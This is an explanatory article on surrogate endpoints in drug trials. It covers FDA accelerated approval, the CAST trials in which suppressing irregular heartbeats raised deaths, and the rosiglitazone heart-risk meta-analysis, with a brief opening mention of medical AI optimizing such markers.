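# Surrogate endpoints in medicine and what they teach about AI that optimizes health measures

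## What a surrogate endpoint is and why trials use one

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a clinical trial uses in place of the benefit patients hope for. A trial of a blood-pressure drug may record blood pressure after twelve weeks instead of strokes after five years. Drug companies and regulators use surrogates because trials can then finish sooner and with far fewer patients. Surrogates helped bring both statins and HIV drugs to market. But some drugs have improved the surrogate while raising the death rate among the patients who took them. Developers of medical AI make a similar substitution when they train a system to keep blood glucose within a range, or judge one by how many polyps a doctor finds with its help.

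### Markers, outcomes and the step between them

Much of the vocabulary comes from two US agencies, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses drugs, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds research. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016) defines a biomarker, or marker, as a characteristic measured as an indicator of normal biology, disease or the body's response to a treatment. Blood glucose, cholesterol, the width of a tumor on a scan and the number of irregular heartbeats in an hour are all markers. A clinical outcome describes how a person "feels, functions or survives", such as pain, the ability to climb stairs, a heart attack or death. The definition of a biomarker explicitly excludes measures of these outcomes. An endpoint is the variable that a trial analyzes to answer its question. A surrogate endpoint is a marker that is used in place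 of a clinical outcome because researchers expect, from biology, epidemiology or earlier trials, that a treatment's effect on the marker will predict its effect on the outcome.

Philosophers separate instrumental value, which a thing has only because of what it brings about, from final value, which it has for its own sake. A lower cholesterol reading has instrumental value. Nobody feels their cholesterol, so lowering it is worthwhile only if fewer heart attacks follow. Living longer and feeling well have final value, though patients differ in how they weigh the two. Ellenberg (1993) made the same point about blood pressure in *Surrogate endpoints*. Lowering it has no immediate benefit for a patient and doesn't improve physical functioning or quality of life. Doctors lower it because trials have shown that doing so reduces heart attacks and strokes.

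The usual argument for prescribing a drug that has only marker evidence is that the marker predicts death and the drug improves the marker, so the drug prevents death. Observation of patients supports the first premise and a short trial supports the second, but neither has tested the conclusion. *Can measurements show if a treatment works?*, from Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (2020), describes this reasoning in the use of drugs against irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Doctors prescribed these drugs widely in the 1980s until the CAST trial found that they raised mortality.

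Ellenberg describes an older case, in which the US Veterans Administration ran several trials of diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic estrogen, in men with prostate cancer between 1960 and 1975. High doses shrank tumors more and delayed the cancer's progression, but men on a low dose or a placebo (a dummy treatment) lived longer, almost certainly because the drug is toxic to the heart. The tumor measurements were accurate, but they could not have detected this harm because it came through an off-target effect, meaning one that does not pass through the marker the drug was designed to change.

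The inference can also miss a benefit. In chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder, interferon gamma protected patients from serious bacterial infections but did not change the laboratory markers through which researchers had expected it to work. Researchers judging the drug by those markers would have rejected it. Ellenberg adds that a marker that tracks benefit under one kind of treatment may not track it under another that works by a different mechanism, which is a concern for any new class of drug.

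### How an outcome trial measures an effect

The direct way to check the conclusion is an outcome trial, a randomized trial large and long enough to count clinical outcomes such as deaths or heart attacks. Chance, rather than the doctor or the patient, decides who receives the drug and who receives a placebo or the usual treatment. With enough patients, this makes the groups similar in age, smoking, severity of disease and even factors nobody thought to record. If the groups then differ in deaths by more than chance would plausibly produce, the treatment is the likely cause. Observational data don't give this assurance. For example, people with high blood glucose also differ from people with normal glucose in weight, diet, income and much else, so comparing them cannot cleanly separate the effect of glucose from the effects of these other differences.

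Suppose 3.0% of patients in the comparison group die within a year, against 2.4% in the treated group. The absolute risk reduction is the difference, 0.6 percentage points, so doctors would have to treat about 167 people for a year to prevent one death. The relative risk is the ratio of 2.4 to 3.0, or 0.80, which is a 20% reduction. Relative figures sound more impressive, but they mean little to a patient without the starting risk. A 20% reduction prevents six deaths per hundred people when the starting risk is 30%, but only six per ten thousand when it is 0.3%.

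Large trials mostly report a third number, the hazard ratio. Patients join a trial at different dates and some drop out, so just counting who died by the end wastes information. Statisticians instead calculate the death rate in each group among patients who are still alive and under observation, then divide the treated group's rate by the comparison group's. A hazard ratio of 0.80 means the death rate was 20% lower with treatment, and 1.25 means it was 25% higher. When events are rare, the hazard ratio and the relative risk are nearly equal. However, a single hazard ratio averages over the whole trial, so a treatment that harms patients early and helps them later can have a hazard ratio close to 1.

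Every such estimate has a margin of error, which researchers usually report as a 95% confidence interval. If the trial were repeated many times and the interval calculated each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. If the interval for a hazard ratio includes 1, the result is consistent with the treatment making no difference.

### The price of counting deaths

Before a trial starts, its designers must decide how many patients to enroll, and this calculation explains most of the appeal of markers. They fix two error rates. A significance level of 5% means that, if the drug does nothing, the trial will still report a difference one time in twenty. Power of 80% means that, if the drug really has the effect they are looking for, the trial will detect it four times in five. For a comparison of two proportions p₁ and p₂, the standard approximation for the number of patients in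 each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal curve that correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. With yearly deaths of 3.0% and 2.4%, the formula gives about 11,500 patients per group, or 23,000 in all. Over the year the designers would expect some 345 deaths in one group and 276 in the other, so the verdict on the drug hangs on a gap of about 69 deaths. Longer follow-up trades patients for time: at the same yearly risks, a three-year trial needs roughly 3,900 per group.

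Now let the same designers measure a marker. They want to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, the standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely readings spread around their average. If systolic blood pressure in the trial population has a standard deviation of 16 mmHg, that is a fall of 8 mmHg. The formula becomes

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5²

and the answer is 63 patients per group. The mortality trial needs about 180 times as many. In the marker trial every patient supplies a reading that can move up or down, while in the mortality trial some 97 patients in a hundred supply only the fact that they survived the year.

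A trial just large enough to show that a drug improves a marker is far too small to show that the drug increases deaths, unless the increase is very large. At a death rate of 3% a year, we would expect about half a death among 63 patients followed for three months. If the drug doubled the death rate, we would expect about one, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

Ellenberg gives other reasons for using markers besides smaller, faster trials. The true outcome may be harder, costlier or more invasive to measure, and in long cancer trials, deaths from other causes and further treatment after a relapse can make survival harder to compare. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, in *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), adds that once effective drugs for high blood pressure or diabetes exist, researchers cannot ethically leave patients on a placebo for years to count their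 strokes.

### How the FDA uses surrogates

The FDA sorts surrogate endpoints by the strength of the evidence behind them. A validated surrogate has a clear biological mechanism and, in most cases, several randomized trials in which the effect on the marker predicted the effect on the outcome. A company can win ordinary ("traditional") approval on such a marker without showing the clinical benefit directly. Each surrogate is validated only for specific benefits. The working group lists LDL cholesterol as a validated surrogate for cardiovascular events, and blood pressure for stroke, heart attack and death. It lists HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, only for microvascular complications (diabetic damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys), not for heart attacks.

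A surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict benefit has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but lacks the clinical data to prove the connection. It can support only accelerated approval, a pathway that the FDA created in 1992 in response to HIV. Researchers at the time knew that the number of certain immune cells fell as the disease advanced and that the first drugs raised it again. They had no trials showing that treated patients developed AIDS less often or lived longer, but regulators approved the drugs because patients had no alternative. The requirements have changed little since then. The disease must be serious, the drug must offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments, and the company must run a trial after approval to confirm the benefit. The full *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) acknowledges that the later trial matters because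 reasonably likely surrogates sometimes fail to predict any benefit. *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, 2022) explains that markers still under evaluation, which the FDA calls candidate surrogates, cannot support an approval at all.

Since 2018 the FDA has published the surrogates it accepts in its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*. According to *Confirming Hope*, a Federation of American Scientists memo that argues for stricter rules, the table lists more than 200 markers without describing the evidence for any of them. The memo also cites a review of 15 validation studies that the FDA conducted for cancer drugs, only one of which found a strong correlation between the surrogate and overall survival. The table does omit markers that once supported accelerated approval if confirmatory trials then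 failed to show the benefit.

The best-known recent dispute over the pathway concerns aducanumab, an antibody sold as Aduhelm. Biogen developed the drug to clear beta-amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In June 2021 the FDA granted it accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid. The agency's outside advisory committee and its own scientific staff had recommended against approval, and its statistical reviewers had found no association between the change in amyloid and the clinical results in the drug's pivotal trials (the trials on which an application for approval rests). Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, then limited coverage to patients in approved studies. IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026) dates the withdrawal of the approval to November 2024, after Biogen had discontinued the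 drug and terminated ENVISION, the confirmatory trial. ENVISION therefore never settled whether the drug helped patients. Lecanemab, another antibody that clears amyloid, also received accelerated approval, and its confirmatory trial led to traditional approval in July 2023. Aducanumab's history is a much stronger argument against approving a drug on a marker that its own trials had failed to connect with benefit than against amyloid as a target.

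Congress tightened the rules in December 2022 with a law that lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be underway before it grants accelerated approval, and gives the agency a faster procedure for withdrawal. The FDA explained how it would use these powers in draft guidance in December 2024 and January 2025. Anbil (2026), in *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24*, reports that companies must now file progress updates every 180 days, and that the FDA had not finalized the guidance as of May 2026. Mishra (2026), in *US FDA Finally Backs Minimal Residual Disease Endpoint For Accelerated Approval*, reports that the agency accepted another surrogate in January 2026, a measure of the cancer left after treatment, as a basis for accelerated approval in myeloma, a blood cancer.

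These safeguards cover only a minority of the drugs that depend on markers. The FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) counts 333 such approvals from the start of the program to June 30, 2025. The pathway accounted for nine of 55 novel drugs in 2023, according to *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*. Surrogate endpoints are far more common across all approvals. AgencyIQ's *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?* reports that 48% of drug approvals used one in 1995–1997 and 60% did in 2015–2017. Nearly half of the 75 pivotal trials for the 49 novel drugs of 2020 had surrogate endpoints, according to Myshko's *Analysis Finds 2020 Drug Approvals Based on Smaller, Less Rigorous Trials* (2022). These figures are not directly comparable, since some count drugs and others count trials. A study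 of 385 approvals of adult cancer drugs from 2006 to the end of 2025, which RAPS summarized in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, found that most rested on surrogate endpoints and were regular approvals for expanded uses of a drug, which do not automatically require later confirmation of the benefit.

In February 2026 the FDA's leaders also announced that the agency would by default ask for one pivotal trial instead of two. The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026) notes that roughly 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs over the previous five years had already won approval on a single study, so the change will mainly affect drugs for common diseases. In June the FDA followed with revised draft guidance, under which a company supports its single trial with "confirmatory evidence". According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues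 Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026), that evidence may be mechanistic data or results from other drugs in the same class. Such support may be enough for a trial that counts deaths, but it is weaker than it looks for a trial that measures a marker, because data on how a drug moves the marker reveal little about what else the drug does. Analysts at RBC Capital Markets, quoted in BioSpace's *It's Official* (2026), expect the FDA to keep asking for additional studies where a trial uses a short-term surrogate, but they called how the agency will apply that discretion "a key unknown".

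## Suppressing irregular heartbeats after a heart attack: the CAST trial

In the 1980s, doctors set out to suppress irregular heartbeats called ventricular premature beats. A normal heartbeat starts in a pacemaker region in one of the heart's upper chambers and spreads down to the ventricles, the lower chambers that pump blood to the lungs and the rest of the body. A ventricular premature beat starts in a ventricle and comes too early. Some people feel it as a skipped beat or a thump, but many feel nothing, and it is usually harmless in a healthy heart.

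Frequent premature beats are more worrying after a heart attack, which occurs when a blocked artery starves part of the heart muscle of blood and the dead muscle turns to scar. Survivors with frequent premature beats were more likely than others to die suddenly, typically from ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver instead of pumping. The beats might have reflected how much muscle the patient had lost, but *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites studies in which frequent beats predicted death independently of the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that each beat pumps out. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the branch of the NIH that later paid for CAST, took the same view, and its *Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS)* describes the potential for saving lives with drugs that suppressed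 the beats as "tremendous".

Independence here means that a doctor who already knows a patient's ejection fraction can predict death better by also counting premature beats. This statistical result doesn't show that removing the beats removes the risk. Two patients with the same ejection fraction can have very different scars, and a scar that produces many premature beats may also be able to sustain fibrillation, in which case the beats are a sign of the danger and not its cause.

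### Prescribing before the outcome trial

Flecainide went on sale in the United States in 1986 and encainide in 1987. Both suppress premature beats very effectively. The FDA had approved them for immediately life-threatening arrhythmias (abnormal heart rhythms) and for less severe ones that caused symptoms, when the doctor judged the benefit worth the risk. The labels already listed the risk that the drugs could worsen some patients' rhythms. Maloney reports that the drugs nevertheless became extremely popular for suppressing benign premature beats, and that advertisements in medical journals had played down the risk. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other by April 1989.

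No outcome trial supported these patients' prescriptions. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* notes that the first systematic review of trials of such drugs, in 1983, found no evidence that they reduced deaths. The NHLBI knew of several trials with at least 100 patients each, but none had shown a significant effect on mortality. It listed the possible explanations: the researchers had chosen the wrong drugs or the wrong patients, the trials had been too small, or treating the arrhythmia had no effect on mortality. Trials of that size could not distinguish between these explanations.

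Mike Lauer, a cardiologist and NIH official, recalls in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) that colleagues considered a placebo trial unethical because they thought the drugs obviously worked. Nobody had tested whether the drugs saved lives. The objection had some force if they did, since half the patients in the trial would go without them while at high risk of sudden death. But without a trial, every future patient might be given a useless or harmful drug. When the trial was run, patients on placebo fared better than those on the drugs.

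### The pilot study and the design of CAST

The NHLBI first ran a pilot study to learn which drugs suppressed premature beats and whether patients would keep taking them. Between 1983 and 1985, the investigators enrolled 502 heart attack survivors and randomly assigned them to encainide, flecainide, moricizine, imipramine or placebo. A drug counted as successful in a patient if it cut premature beats by at least 70% and runs of consecutive premature beats by at least 90%. *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) gives success rates of 83% for flecainide, 70% for encainide, 66% for moricizine and 52% for imipramine. *Moricizine* (Vanerio and Maloney, 1992) gives a rate of 79% for encainide but ranks the drugs in the same order.

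Premature beats fell enough to count as a treatment success in 37% of patients on placebo. These beats vary a lot from day to day, so when a study enrolls people on a day when they have many, some will have fewer later whatever they take. A doctor who prescribed a drug, repeated the recording and saw fewer beats would have credited the drug. Harm was just as hard to judge in individual patients, because 19% of those on placebo had a serious event within a year, such as death, heart failure or a worse arrhythmia, that a doctor could have blamed on the drug if they had been taking one.

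Encainide and flecainide did very well by the pilot's criteria. They suppressed the most irregular beats, and patients on them reported fewer adverse effects than patients on placebo. But with about 100 patients in each group, the pilot was too small to reveal a change in deaths. The excess that CAST later found would have meant about five extra deaths per group.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling in 1987. It accepted people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six premature beats an hour on a portable recorder, and had few or no symptoms from them. It also set an upper limit on the ejection fraction, so most patients had a weakened heart. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the institute's summary of the design, describes an open-label phase in which the investigators tried the study drugs in turn, with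 both doctor and patient knowing the treatment. Patients went on to the main trial only if they tolerated a drug and it cut their premature beats by at least 80% and their runs of premature beats by at least 90%. By March 30, 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the open-label phase and 1,727 (75%) had met the target. The investigators then randomly assigned each of these patients to the drug that had worked for them or to a matching placebo, without doctor or patient knowing which.

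This selection favored the drugs, because everyone who went on to an active drug had already responded to it. If suppressing the beats prevented sudden death, it should have done so in these patients. However, anyone who died or deteriorated in the open-label phase never reached the randomized comparison, so the trial could not detect harm in the first weeks of treatment.

### Deaths on encainide and flecainide

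In April 1989 an independent safety board reviewed the interim data. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on matching placebos (3.0%). *Preliminary report* (1989), published that August, gives a relative risk of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). For deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests, which the drugs were meant to prevent, the relative risk was 3.6. The investigators stopped both drugs, and the institute told the press before doctors could read a paper on the results. Maloney describes frightened patients calling doctors who knew no more than they did, but he also gives the institute's defense that alerting physicians separately would have taken several months and might have led to more deaths.

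The final report, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991), covers 1,498 patients and divides the deaths by cause.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Noncardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

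The death rates were 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, a difference of 4.8 percentage points. That is one extra death for about every 21 patients who took the drugs for an average of ten months. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 2.5 to 7.2 points, so the true figure could plausibly be between one extra death per 40 patients and one per 14.

CAST could detect the harm with so few patients only because the harm was so large. If the drugs had raised mortality by a quarter, from 3.5% to about 4.4%, a trial would have needed about 7,700 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, according to the sample-size formula for two proportions. That is ten times as many as CAST had. A drug that did this much harm could have stayed in use for years.

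More patients on the drugs also died of cardiac causes other than arrhythmia. Most of these deaths were from shock, a collapse of the circulation, after a new heart attack (11 patients on the drugs against 3 on placebo). The two groups had similar numbers of new heart attacks, fainting spells, episodes of heart failure and nonfatal arrhythmias, so a safety check limited to surviving patients would have missed the harm.

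The investigators later used data from CAST and its sequel to compare 1,778 patients whose irregular heartbeats were easy to suppress with 1,173 whose irregular heartbeats were hard to suppress. The first group had 41% fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests. These patients were older on average, but they had better pumping function and fewer of them had a history of heart failure or earlier heart attacks. After the investigators adjusted for such differences, the gap was still 34%. A good response to the drug was therefore partly a sign that the patient was at lower risk.

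This result helps explain how experienced cardiologists could believe in the drugs. Doctors who followed their own patients would have noticed that those who responded to treatment lived longer than those who didn't, and would naturally have concluded that suppression saved lives. CAST randomly assigned responders to continue the drug or take a placebo, and those who took the drug died at more than twice the rate of those who took the placebo.

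### Moricizine and CAST-II

Moricizine had shown no significant excess of deaths by April 1989, so the investigators continued the trial with only that drug, as CAST-II. CAST's patients had been at fairly low risk, so they arguably had little to gain from the drugs. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) reports one-year mortality of 3.9% on placebo, lower than in earlier studies of heart attack survivors. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the investigators changed the protocol to recruit people more likely to have serious arrhythmias. They enrolled patients within 90 days of a heart attack, required an ejection fraction of 40% or less, and admitted patients with worse arrhythmias. They also allowed a higher dose.

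The investigators also added a comparison group to the opening phase. For the first 14 days, some patients received moricizine and the others placebo or no treatment. Of the 665 patients on moricizine, 17 died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of the 660 in the comparison group. That is about one extra event for every 48 patients in two weeks. The investigators stopped the trial in August 1991, partly because of these deaths and partly because they calculated that finishing it had less than an 8% chance of showing a survival benefit. By then, arrhythmia had caused 49 deaths or cardiac arrests on moricizine and 42 on placebo in the long-term phase, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

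The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) quotes the investigators' conclusion that the treatment was "not only ineffective but also harmful". The evidence of harm comes from 20 events in total, all in the first two weeks. Over the longer term, the trial found no benefit, which is a weaker finding than harm. The original CAST design would have missed the early harm because those patients would have died before randomization.

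Earlier safety data had hinted at the danger. Vanerio and Maloney report that, among 908 patients, doctors attributed four deaths to rhythms that moricizine had probably caused, all within seven days of the first dose. In their review, published early in 1992, they still described CAST as under way. They nonetheless thought the drug might gain wide acceptance because it suppressed premature beats well and patients reported few side effects.

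### How the drugs can cause fatal rhythms

Each heartbeat is an electrical wave that passes from cell to cell through the muscle. A cell fires when channels in its membrane open and sodium rushes in, and the resulting current sets off the next cell. Encainide and flecainide block these channels, so each cell fires more sluggishly and the wave travels more slowly. Among sodium channel blockers, their subgroup (class IC) slows the wave most.

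The slowing removes premature beats because an early impulse is often weak. The impulse may come from a small patch of irritable muscle at the edge of a scar, and when the surrounding cells need a stronger stimulus to fire, it dies out before it can spread, so the extra beats disappear from the recording.

Fatal rhythms after a heart attack usually depend on reentry, in which an electrical wave circles back and excites muscle it has already passed through. Normally, the wave stops after crossing the ventricles because the cells behind it are briefly unable to fire again (the refractory period). Scar can split the wave into two branches that pass on either side of the dead tissue. If one branch is blocked and the other travels slowly, the slow branch can reach the far end of the blocked path after the muscle there has recovered. It then travels back up that path to its starting point and keeps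 circling, exciting the ventricles much faster than the normal heartbeat. If the circling wave breaks up into several, the ventricles fibrillate.

The condition for a lasting loop is simple:

length of the loop > speed of the wave × refractory period

Suppose the wave travels at 50 cm per second and the muscle needs a quarter of a second to recover, its refractory period. The wave can then keep circulating only in a loop longer than 12.5 cm, which is hard to fit around a scar. If damage has slowed the wave to 20 cm per second, a 5 cm loop is enough. If a drug then halves that speed, 2.5 cm is enough. Doubling the refractory period would cancel the drug's effect, but class IC drugs hardly change the refractory period. The drug can still break some loops by stopping the wave where conduction is weakest. It can therefore eliminate the small disturbances that a recorder counts while making a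 larger and more dangerous one possible.

Ischemia, a shortage of blood to living muscle, makes matters worse. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, explain that ischemic cells are already partly discharged and acidic, with fewer sodium channels available to open. A drug that blocks some of the remaining channels can slow the wave severely in one place and stop it in another, the combination that reentry requires. Sodium-channel blockers of this type act more strongly when the heart beats faster, so their effect may be greatest during exertion or distress. Flecainide also weakens the heart's contraction, which may help explain the deaths from shock.

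The physics of reentry is well established, but its role in the CAST deaths is an inference. Echt and colleagues wrote in 1991 that the mechanism remained unknown, and the evidence since then has been indirect. Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, counted the events in CAST that appeared to result from ischemia. They found the same rate in both groups, 21% over a year, but 55 of these events were fatal on the drugs and 17 on placebo. On this reading, the drugs made attacks of ischemia more likely to be fatal without making them more frequent, which also fits the similar numbers of nonfatal events in the final report. However, the analysis is weakened because the investigators had to infer after the fact which events were ischemic.

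Akiyama, Pawitan and colleagues, in *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide*, compared patients whose heart attacks had left an abnormal Q wave on the electrocardiogram with patients whose attacks had not. An abnormal Q wave usually indicates a large area of dead muscle, while attacks without one tend to leave more living muscle with a poor blood supply (ischemia). On placebo, 1.0% of patients without a Q wave died or had a cardiac arrest, against 4.6% of those with one. On the drugs, the rates were 8.7% and 7.8%. The relative risk from the drugs was 8.7 in patients without a Q wave and 1.7 in the others, which suggests that ischemia mattered more than scar. The 8.7 estimate is uncertain because 1.0% of the placebo patients without a Q wave is only about two people. Other CAST analyses found higher mortality on the drugs in almost every subgroup, so ischemia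 may have worsened the harm without being necessary for it.

Animal experiments support parts of the account. *Mechanism of lethal proarrhythmia observed in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (Packer, Munger and colleagues, 1997) reports that studies of flecainide in animals with healing or old heart attacks had all found that the drug made ventricular arrhythmias easier to provoke. However, these arrhythmias were relatively stable, unlike the sudden fibrillation that presumably killed most of the patients who died in CAST. In pigs, ischemia first weakened and then reversed the protection that sodium-channel blockers normally gave against fibrillation. Direct evidence also comes from people with more dangerous rhythms than CAST allowed. In *Inefficacy and proarrhythmic effects of flecainide and encainide*, a study at the University of California, San Francisco, the arrhythmia worsened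 soon after treatment began in 5 of 16 patients on encainide.

If the mechanism is right, the danger should depend on the state of the heart muscle, and flecainide might be acceptable in some patients whom guidelines now exclude. Doctors still use it for atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder of the upper chambers, in people whose hearts are otherwise sound. Karakasis and colleagues argue that guidelines apply CAST too broadly, to nearly every kind of structural heart disease. Fewer than one in five CAST patients had undergone angioplasty to open a blocked artery, so many probably still had heart muscle that was short of blood. They cite an Emory University study in which patients with obstructed coronary arteries did much worse on class IC drugs, such as flecainide, than on sotalol, a drug of another class (hazard ratio 3.80), while selected patients without obstruction showed no increase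 in mortality. But doctors in that study chose each patient's drug, and may well have kept class IC drugs for healthier patients. Karakasis and colleagues accept that the evidence is too weak to change practice without prospective studies.

### Estimates of the death toll

CAST measured excess deaths among its own patients but could not measure how many people the drugs killed in ordinary practice, and published estimates of that number differ enormously. The best-known comes from Thomas Moore's *Deadly Medicine* (Simon & Schuster, 1995), whose subtitle blames the drugs for the deaths of "tens of thousands" of heart patients. *Testing Treatments* repeats an estimate that, at the peak of their use, the drugs caused tens of thousands of premature deaths a year in the United States, a yearly toll higher than the number of Americans killed in action during the whole Vietnam War.

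CAST's excess death rate of 4.8 percentage points over ten months is roughly 5.8 points a year. If all 200,000 people on encainide or flecainide in 1989 had run the same added risk, the drugs would have caused about 11,600 extra deaths a year. This is probably too high, because many users had never had a heart attack and took the drugs for other rhythm disorders. For the Vietnam comparison to hold, the drugs would have had to cause more than 40,000 deaths a year, which means about 700,000 people with the same added risk as the CAST patients. That is only possible if we include the older sodium-channel blockers, which far more people took, and assume they were just as dangerous, although CAST did not test them.

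Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, tried to check Moore's claim against national statistics. They fitted a straight line to US death rates from coronary disease between 1982 and 1991 and found no bump as sales of the new drugs rose and then collapsed. The age-adjusted rate fell steadily, from 126 per 100,000 in 1985 to 110 in 1988 and 103 in 1990. They concluded that the data easily excluded an excess of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year.

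This is good evidence that approving the two drugs did not cause additional deaths on that scale, but weaker evidence that the drugs killed few people. Anderson and colleagues also found that total sales of sodium-channel blockers did not grow when the new drugs arrived, so flecainide or encainide must have replaced an older drug for many patients. If the older drug was also harmful, the switch would not have visibly raised the national death rate, however many people both drugs had killed. A straight line fitted to ten years of data can also hide a modest effect, especially while better care and less smoking were lowering the rate. It therefore remains plausible that the two drugs together killed thousands of people over their years of wide use, but nobody has a reliable count.

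Sales of class IC drugs fell by 75% after CAST, but doctors were much slower to give up the older sodium-channel blockers. *Doctors are prescribing fewer and safer antiarrhythmic drugs than in the 1980s*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports 5.5 million US outpatient prescriptions for sodium-channel blockers of all kinds in 1995, six years after the trial, and 2.4 million in 2000. Many of these were for atrial fibrillation, but the agency notes that some doctors were still prescribing antiarrhythmic drugs for ischemic heart disease without support from clinical trials.

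## Lowering blood glucose with rosiglitazone

The harm in CAST was clear within ten months because encainide and flecainide more than doubled the death rate. Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia, was much harder to judge. It lowered blood glucose but caused heart failure in some patients, and researchers still disagree about whether it also caused heart attacks. Neither the large outcome trial of rosiglitazone nor the main pooled analyses showed that it raised total mortality, although writers often cite it as a drug that improved a marker and killed patients.

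### HbA1c and the approval of 1999

In type 2 diabetes the body responds poorly to insulin, the hormone that lets muscle and fat take up glucose, so glucose builds up in the blood. Blood glucose rises and falls with meals, but HbA1c is steadier. It is the percentage of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, that has glucose attached. The glucose stays attached until the cell dies, and red blood cells live for three or four months. Doctors usually diagnose diabetes at an HbA1c of 6.5% or above.

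HbA1c is a validated surrogate only for damage to small blood vessels, but most people with diabetes die of other causes. In *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*, Nissen and Wolski (2007) attribute more than 65% of deaths among people with diabetes to cardiovascular causes and describe the effect of glucose control on the large arteries as unpredictable. The ACCORD trial later tested whether aiming for near-normal HbA1c is safe.

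Rosiglitazone could also affect the heart in ways unrelated to glucose. It activates PPAR-gamma, a receptor in the cell nucleus that turns genes up or down. Muscle and fat then respond better to insulin and draw more glucose from the blood. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* (Erdmann, Charbonnel and Wilcox, 2009) describes a study of more than 300 genes that rosiglitazone and two related drugs regulate, with only partial overlap between the three. The drugs also make the body retain salt and water, which causes swelling and weight gain and gives the heart more fluid to pump. Rosiglitazone's label reported an average rise of 18.6% in LDL cholesterol after 26 weeks on the higher dose. HbA1c does not measure fluid retention, cholesterol or the drug's other effects beyond glucose.

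The FDA approved rosiglitazone in 1999 because it lowered glucose and HbA1c. Five of the trials that GSK submitted had 2,760 patients in total, and Nissen and Wolski note that the early studies were too small to measure any effect on the small-vessel or large-vessel complications of diabetes. European regulators approved the drug a year later but asked for an outcome trial after approval, because they knew that drugs of this class caused fluid retention and possibly heart failure. Doctors prescribed the drug widely before that trial had produced a result. Kazi (2007), in *Rosiglitazone and implications for pharmacovigilance*, counts more than a million prescriptions in England in the year to March 2006. Worldwide sales passed $2.5 billion a year, according to Caffrey (2020) in *Deeper Dive Into Rosiglitazone Data Reveals Link to CV Risk*.

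### A meta-analysis with 158 heart attacks

Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski, of the Cleveland Clinic, published their meta-analysis in May 2007. A meta-analysis combines the results of separate trials, which can reveal an effect that each trial alone is too small to detect. Nissen and Wolski included trials that compared rosiglitazone with a placebo or another diabetes drug for more than 24 weeks. Most of the data came from a public registry on GSK's website, and 26 of the 35 trials they took from it had never appeared in a journal.

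The 42 trials had 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone and 12,283 in comparison groups. There were 86 heart attacks on rosiglitazone and 72 in the comparison groups, and 39 cardiovascular deaths against 22. Nissen and Wolski reported odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't, and when events are rare, the ratio of the odds in two groups is almost the same as the relative risk. The odds ratio was 1.43 for heart attack (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98) and 1.64 for cardiovascular death (0.98 to 2.74). For death from any cause it was 1.18 (0.89 to 1.55), which is compatible with no effect.

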